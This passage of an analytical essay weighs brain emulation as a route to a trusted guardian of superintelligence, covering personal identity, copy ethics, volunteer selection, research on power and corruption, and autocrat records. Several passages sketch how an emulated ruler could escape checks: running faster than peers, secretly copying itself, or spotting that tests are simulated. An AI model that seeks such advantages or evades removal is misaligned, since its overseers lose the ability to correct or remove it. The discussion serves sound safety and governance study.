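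In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teleportation into a body made of new matter, and 31 per cent thought the person would die. Among those who favoured psychological continuity, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who favoured a biological view. The survey had no question about uploading, where survival would also require the software to be conscious.

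Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. Sandberg and Bostrom thought gradual replacement was unlikely to be the first method used, so the first person copied would probably not have the option Chalmers prefers.

### Agar's wager

Agar argues that a person can decide against uploading without settling these debates. He calls this Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. Someone whose brain is destroyed in uploading gains a longer life and a far more powerful mind if Searle is wrong, but dies if he is right. Someone who refuses lives either way, and can still use medicine and implants that leave the brain intact. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent confident that computers can think should refuse.

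Whether that is right depends on how much better the uploaded life would be. If refusing has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, an 80 per cent chance of success is worth taking when success is worth more than 1.25. If the person also thinks there is only an even chance that a conscious copy would be them, the chance of success falls to 40 per cent, and success has to be worth more than 2.5.

Agar expects the extra benefit to seem small. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same. Similarly, modest enhancements would satisfy most of the desires people have now. Radical enhancement might even remove some of those desires, and he thinks most parents would be chilled by the prospect of no longer caring about their children. He makes an exception for people who are about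 to die anyway. But he expects medicine to extend lives greatly before uploading is possible, so most candidates would still have a lot to lose.

The philosopher Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that people cannot avoid every action that might kill them, because too many actions carry some risk. He also thinks uploading is less risky than Agar supposes. Levy's first point shows that a rule against taking any chance of death is unworkable, but a 20 per cent chance is far more than people accept in daily life.

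The wager is only about self-interest, so it does not count against a source person who volunteers in order to protect humanity.

### Whether a repeated life counts again

Once one emulation exists, copying it is much cheaper than scanning another person. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether the copies would be worth as much as new people. He imagines a group of 21-year-olds who are about to die of a disease that has spared their brains. Scientists can either run one good emulated life for each of them or run exactly the same life many times for one of them, Alice. The emulations have no effect on the outside world, and no copy of Alice knows about the others.

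If each life has its own value and values add up, the two choices are equally good, and repeating Alice's life takes fewer resources. Kent describes two intuitions against this. One is that repeating her life adds nothing, even for Alice. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, all the identical runs might amount to a single set of experiences. The runs are also hard to count, because someone could regard one computer as several by imagining each wire split lengthwise.

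The weaker intuition is that repeating a life adds something, but less than a new life would. Kent finds it hard not to feel that a billion identical Alices would be a poorer creation than a billion different people. It may also be unfair to give every life to Alice and none to the other people who could have been created.

Tiny differences between the copies would hardly change this. If one shade of colour flickered once or twice in each of Alice's lives, no two lives would be identical, but together they would surely be worth little more. Kent worries that an AI told to create as many good lives as possible might run the most easily emulated life everywhere. A rule against near-copies would need a measure of how similar two lives are, and a careless measure could imply that some people alive today count for less because they resemble one another.

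Because copies soon diverge, Kent's question applies mainly to repeated runs from one saved state, such as safety tests. His example gives developers little reason to conclude that a thousand identical runs of a painful test are no worse than one, though they might be tempted to. The example concerns lives worth living, and the feeling that repetition is dull is little reason to discount pain.

### What the answers would change

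The safety argument depends on the copy behaving as the source person would and keeping their values, not on its being the same person. Walker (2011) argues that uploading preserves a person's type but not the token, much as a new printing preserves a novel but not a particular book. Preserving the type is enough for everyone the copy is supposed to protect. Identity matters mainly to the source person and those close to them. The philosopher Wang Huaping argues that uploading cannot give the source person what they want whether or not the copy is conscious, because an unconscious copy's survival is pointless and a conscious copy's experience belongs to the copy.

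Consciousness is not strictly necessary for safety. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) notes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. If a copy felt nothing, developers could presumably test, pause and delete it without wronging it. Mandelbaum doubts that such a copy would be so useful, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. An upload without feelings might have no motives, and so perhaps no beliefs, leaving its makers with a giant calculator they did not know how to control.

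How an unconscious copy would act would depend on why it was unconscious. If it reproduced every function of the brain and lacked only living tissue, it would act like the source person, including when someone was in distress. If it lacked the chemistry behind mood and motivation, it would probably act differently, and testers could notice.

An unconscious guardian serving billions of conscious people would not make their lives worse. In Scientific American, Baum warns of a worse outcome, in which unconscious uploads replace biological humans and the emotions and experiences that make life worth living disappear. Competition could cause this in an economy like the one Hanson describes, where employers choose copies because they are cheap. The copies would still talk about their happiness, so the loss might go unnoticed.

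If the copies were conscious, a future full of them could contain good lives, though Baum adds that their emotions might be less pleasant than humans'. But people would also have the same duties to the copies as to any other person. Seth thinks nobody should deliberately try to create conscious machines.

While it remains unknown whether a copy would be conscious, the cautious assumption depends on the decision being made. Developers deciding how to treat a copy should follow Sandberg's principle and assume that it can suffer, but a society deciding whether copies may replace its people should allow for the possibility that they feel nothing.

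## Who would be chosen, and what power does to people

If a copy starts with its source person's values, somebody has to decide whose values to use. Feygin and colleagues looked for guidance in how institutions choose presidents, Supreme Court judges, the United Nations secretary-general and astronauts. They advise against a popular election, though they think one may suit a large country with some checks on its president. Their closest model is the early American space programme, which recruited experienced pilots as volunteers and taught them for a year before giving each a specialty.

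### A selection process borrowed from the astronauts

The process would have three stages:

1. The project advertises all over the world. Applicants give their age and medical history and write a short essay on why they want to become an emulation. The project rejects anyone under 21 or over 65 and anyone who has had a brain injury.
2. The remaining applicants take tests of personality, values and intelligence. The project deliberately makes this stage rather long and tedious, so that people with little interest drop out.
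3. A small group lives with the research team for as long as the project can afford. The team watches how the candidates treat people, teaches them any skills they lack and checks that they understand what they have volunteered for.

Feygin and colleagues would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, people convicted of violent crimes, and people with certain diagnoses, including schizophrenia and antisocial or narcissistic personality disorder. Their ideal candidate is happy, compassionate and averse to conflict. On a standard list of ten human values, they want someone who cares about independence, achievement, novelty and other people's welfare, and who cares less about tradition and power. If possible, they would upload several AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one copy goes wrong.

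Some of these aims conflict. AI safety researchers would feel much the same pressure to volunteer as the staff whom the project excludes. Someone who avoids conflict may be pleasant company but do poorly as a guardian, who would have to stop determined people from building dangerous AI. The tedious tests would also favour the applicants who most want to be uploaded, some of whom may want this for bad reasons.

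### Predicting conduct that nobody has shown

An employer can check a selection test by hiring people and comparing their later work with their scores. No project could do this for a guardian, because nobody has ever had control of a superintelligence. The space programme had an easier task because a test pilot's record showed how he behaved when an aircraft failed at high speed, which was a reasonable guide to how he would behave in a failing spacecraft. The closest equivalent for a guardian would be a record of holding high office and using it well. But even presidents have been constrained by rivals, courts and elections, and few of them would pass a test that required little interest in power.

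Living together would help expose people who are pleasant only in interviews, since it is harder to fake good temper for a year than for an hour. Feygin and colleagues hope to see the candidates "as they are naturally", but the candidates would know that the team was watching and that their selection depended on their behaviour. They would also have no real power over one another. The stage would probably catch quarrelsome or careless people but miss someone patient enough to behave well until the selection was over.

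The risk of choosing badly depends heavily on how accurate the tests are. If a project picked the best of 1,000 candidates using scores that had a correlation of only 0.3 with their real conduct, as in the earlier invented example, the person chosen would have about a 15 per cent chance of behaving worse than the average person. If the correlation were 0.6, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. The project could not find out which correlation was closer to the truth before handing over power.

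### Who would volunteer

Only people who apply can take the tests, and an advertisement can attract an unusual group. For *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2007), the psychologists Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement for a psychological study, only one of which mentioned prison life. The people who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a calculating readiness to manipulate others), and lower on empathy. An invitation to become the first superintelligence might have a similar effect.

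Yampolskiy, who helped to devise the selection scheme, had earlier warned with Kaj Sotala that uploading might appeal to psychopaths. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested the idea on 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited online. They took personality tests and then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines to upload himself by gradual replacement. His body collapses and he wakes up inside a computer. The participants then answered nine questions about whether he had acted rightly.

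| Trait | Correlation with approval |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |
| Willingness to harm one person to save several | 0.26 |
| Disgust at sexual matters | −0.32 |

These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.18 means that Machiavellianism accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in approval. Laakasuo and colleagues had predicted that psychopathy would matter, not Machiavellianism. When the link with psychopathy proved fragile, they put Machiavellianism into the model instead and found a stronger link, so researchers should test that result on a new sample before anyone relies on it.

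The story may explain part of the link. The scientist goes ahead on his own because permits for human experiments would take too long, so someone who approves of him may like uploading or may just not mind people who ignore rules. Approving of a fictional scientist is also very different from volunteering to be scanned. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* describes a study that comes closer to measuring willingness. In it, 450 people answered questions about enhancing themselves with technology, and those with darker personalities were keener on the idea.

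Even a weak correlation can matter if only the most enthusiastic people apply. Suppose the volunteers are the 1 per cent of people who approve most strongly of uploading, and the correlation of 0.18 between approval and Machiavellianism holds for them too. Their average Machiavellianism would be about half a standard deviation above that of the general population. About 6 per cent of them would be as Machiavellian as the top 2 per cent or so of the general population.

 

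That is nearly three times the usual share, but most volunteers would still be ordinary in this respect, and careful screening could remove many of the others. However, Machiavellian people are the most likely to recognize what a personality test measures and adjust their answers accordingly.

Other research suggests the pool of applicants would be unusual in more ways. Kaj Sotala's *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018) summarises four earlier studies with 952 participants, in which people who valued purity were more likely to condemn uploading. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a later survey of 1,007 people, approval was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt their lives mattered. Feygin and colleagues want contented people with strong ties to their communities, who may be among the least likely to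 apply.

Volunteers would probably also be unusually tolerant of risk, because the first scans are likely to destroy the brain and may not work. Anyone who accepts that risk either rejects Agar's wager, has little to lose, or is willing to die for the project. Such courage is admirable in an astronaut but could be dangerous in a guardian, because someone who readily gambles with their own life may also gamble with other people's. Many of today's uploading enthusiasts also worry about AI safety, which is one reason for hope, but that overlap might disappear if uploading became a popular way to escape death.

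### Choosing among the dead

A project could avoid asking healthy people to take that risk by scanning brains already in storage. Several hundred people have had their brains or bodies preserved at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology will revive them. They have nothing more to lose from a destructive scan. Most of them wanted to live longer, which is a less worrying motive than wanting to rule.

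But the third stage of the selection process, living with each candidate for a year, would be impossible because these candidates are dead. The project would have to judge their character from letters and relatives' memories. Many of the people in storage were old or ill when they died, and older preservation methods may have damaged the structures that a scan needs to record. Their agreement to be revived also doesn't cover policing the world.

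A better version would screen thousands of living people now, observe them over decades and arrange to preserve those who still seemed suitable when they died of natural causes. It would then choose among them once scanning worked. Volunteering would no longer mean choosing to die, so the volunteers should be less reckless. But the process would take a lifetime, and the people preserved would be much older than Feygin and colleagues' limit of 65.

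### Experiments on power

Powerful people may behave badly because power changed them or because bad people sought power. Careful selection can deal with the second cause but not the first. Researchers can separate the two causes in experiments by assigning power at random.

In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), an early study, the psychologist David Kipnis asked students to manage fictitious workers. Some managers could change the workers' pay or fire them, while others had to rely on persuasion. All the workers produced the same output. The managers with more power gave more orders, thought less of their workers and wanted less to do with them socially.

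The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is the most famous study of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence. Philip Zimbardo chose two dozen young men for their mental stability and assigned them at random to be guards or prisoners. Some guards became so abusive that he stopped the experiment after six days. Recordings later revealed that the organisers had urged guards to be tough, so the abuse may not mean that screening doesn't work. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study for the BBC without such encouragement, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

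Other findings about power have failed to replicate. A 2010 experiment reported that standing in a dominant posture changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested this again with 200 participants, nearly five times as many, and found neither effect. This does not refute Kipnis, because posture is a poor substitute for real power. But few experiments on power and moral conduct have had a large independent replication.

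*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment played for real money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive, and some options enriched the leader but left the group as a whole worse off. Leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and more freedom to decide. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is a problem for a project that relies on choosing an honest person, although a game lasting an hour or two is very different from ruling the world.

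The same experiment found the most corruption among powerful leaders with high testosterone. In an emulation, developers could change the level of a simulated hormone. This might make a guardian less corruptible, but it would also change the personality they had carefully selected.

Other researchers have found that the effect of power depends on a person's character. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues measured how important being moral was to people's sense of themselves. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and those with a strong one acted less selfishly. An earlier study by Serena Chen and colleagues similarly found that people who habitually attended to others' needs became more considerate in a position of power, while those who kept count of favours became less so.

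These results support choosing the source person carefully, but they come from mild and brief experiences of power. DeCelles and colleagues studied single decisions, whereas Bendahan and colleagues studied repeated ones, which are closer to holding office. Good character may therefore improve how someone uses power at first without determining how they use it later.

Emulation would allow a more direct experiment. Developers could start two copies from the same saved state, give one authority over a simulated community and the other none, and compare them after a year. Because the copies would start with the same character, any consistent difference across many pairs would be due to power. The experiment would raise all the objections to deceiving and restarting copies, and a clever copy might guess that its subjects were not real.

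### The record of autocrats

Historical rulers held power for longer and with more at stake. Economists studying them have mostly looked at economic growth. Growth is an imperfect measure of whether a ruler is good, but data on it exist for many countries and long periods.

It is hard to tell whether a ruler affects growth, because a bad economy can also bring down a ruler. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2003) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. In Mozambique, for example, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in 1986.

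Jones and Olken's 2003 draft also reported that growth rates rose by an average of 3 per cent after the deaths of highly autocratic leaders. That figure compares the last years of one ruler with the first years of the next, so it may mean only that autocrats govern badly when they have been in office too long. Papaioannou and van Zanden argue that they do, because of the poor information that Popper warned about and the effect of repeated success on a dictator's personality. If they are right, an emulation that never aged would still become a worse ruler with time.

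Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked for benevolent autocrats in data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They counted the autocrats whose countries grew significantly faster or slower than average. Even if rulers made no difference, about 2.5 per cent of them would fall into each group by chance.

| Group | Unusually fast growth | Unusually slow growth |
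|---|---|---|
| Expected from luck alone | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All 661 autocrats | 3.3% (about 22) | 6.8% (about 45) |
| The 189 who ruled for more than ten years | 2.1% (4) | 5.8% (11) |

Compared with what chance would predict, successful autocrats were about as common and harmful ones well over twice as common. Rizio and Skali repeated the count in 68 ways and never found significantly more successful autocrats than expected, using the usual 5 per cent threshold. They also found that growth did not clearly improve when successful autocrats took office, which suggests that many inherited a boom. Growth did fall when harmful ones took office.

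This doesn't prove that there are no good autocrats. Growth varies so much from year to year that a moderately good ruler would be hard to distinguish from a lucky one. Rizio and Skali also count partly democratic countries as autocracies. But the same test readily detected bad rulers. And fast growth is a generous measure of benevolence, because a selfish ruler may also want a rich country.

Supporters of an appointed guardian can fairly object that nobody screened these rulers for kindness, and that many of them fought their way to the top. We cannot tell from their record how a carefully chosen person would have ruled. The record is stronger evidence about the effects of unchecked power, since even well-meaning rulers received poor information and their mistakes went uncorrected. Rizio and Skali mention Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine that nobody had the power to stop.

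### Several people instead of one

Rizio and Skali also describe a theory of why some autocracies prosper. An autocrat governs well when the group that put them in power is secure enough to remove them, and governs badly after escaping its control. On this theory, good results depend more on the ruler's situation than on their character.

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, found some support for this. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies where a party, army or legislature limited the ruler, and 1.37 per cent in autocracies where one person or a small elite held power. In more careful comparisons, the disadvantage of this last group was statistically clear in three of seven versions, and the result depended mainly on how researchers measured the concentration of power.

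Their second category should worry anyone who plans to replace a single guardian with a council. Blattman and colleagues treat rule by a small elite as much the same as rule by one person, because neither has institutions to restrain it. Five emulations who answered to nobody would belong in that category. Rulers can also remove existing institutional checks on their power, as Blattman and colleagues describe Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping doing.

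A group of five offers protection if its members fail independently, but one project would choose all five with the same tests. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests have a serious flaw, in which case each person chosen has a 60 per cent chance of being malicious. Even if each person's overall chance of being malicious is still 10 per cent, as in the earlier example of five people deciding by majority, the chance of a malicious majority rises from just under 1 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. Uploading five safety researchers who trained together would not reduce this danger, but having a separate organisation choose each member by a different method would.

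Members could also watch one another, as long as none gained a large advantage in computing power. If one ran ten times faster than the rest, it could do a week's planning while the others had only 17 hours to notice. A member who secretly made copies of itself could gain a similar advantage. Equal speeds and an outside count of running copies would therefore matter as much as voting rules.

Another remedy is to hand over power in stages, giving a copy more authority only after it has used a smaller amount well. This produces the evidence that screening lacks, but slowly. A copy that resists 100 temptations in a row could still have about a 3 per cent chance of giving in each time. As with Turchin's tests of a guardian, somebody could take the power back at every stage except the last. Staged power is therefore safest if the final stage never comes and an independent group can always remove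 the copy.

### Whom the chosen people would represent

Most people might refuse to accept even a well-chosen group. Wyeth suggested choosing the first few batches of emulations partly for philosophical competence, so that early mistakes about values would not become permanent. Dai said such a group would not represent humanity because, for example, philosophical competence correlates with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented. About three-quarters of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center.

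The bias could grow after the first batch. Wyeth said that if he were an early emulation, he would probably next try to upload many rationalists, members of the online community where he and Dai were writing. He meant this as a way to share power, but he would be sharing it with people who already thought much as he did.

Feygin and colleagues want candidates from many cultures, partly because people may find it easier to accept an emulation that knows their language and traditions. But they also prefer people who care little about tradition, which works against this aim. Quotas would only partly help, since a devout person who volunteers for uploading is probably unusual among devout people. A lottery among everyone who passed the tests would stop the organisers from favouring their friends, but it would not make the pool any less skewed.

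How representative the people chosen need to be depends on the job. Ten emulated researchers who study AI safety and publish their results need to be competent and honest, but few people would ask whether they were typical of humanity. If the same ten decided which technologies the world could have, people who did not share their values would have good reason to demand a say in choosing them and a way to dismiss them.
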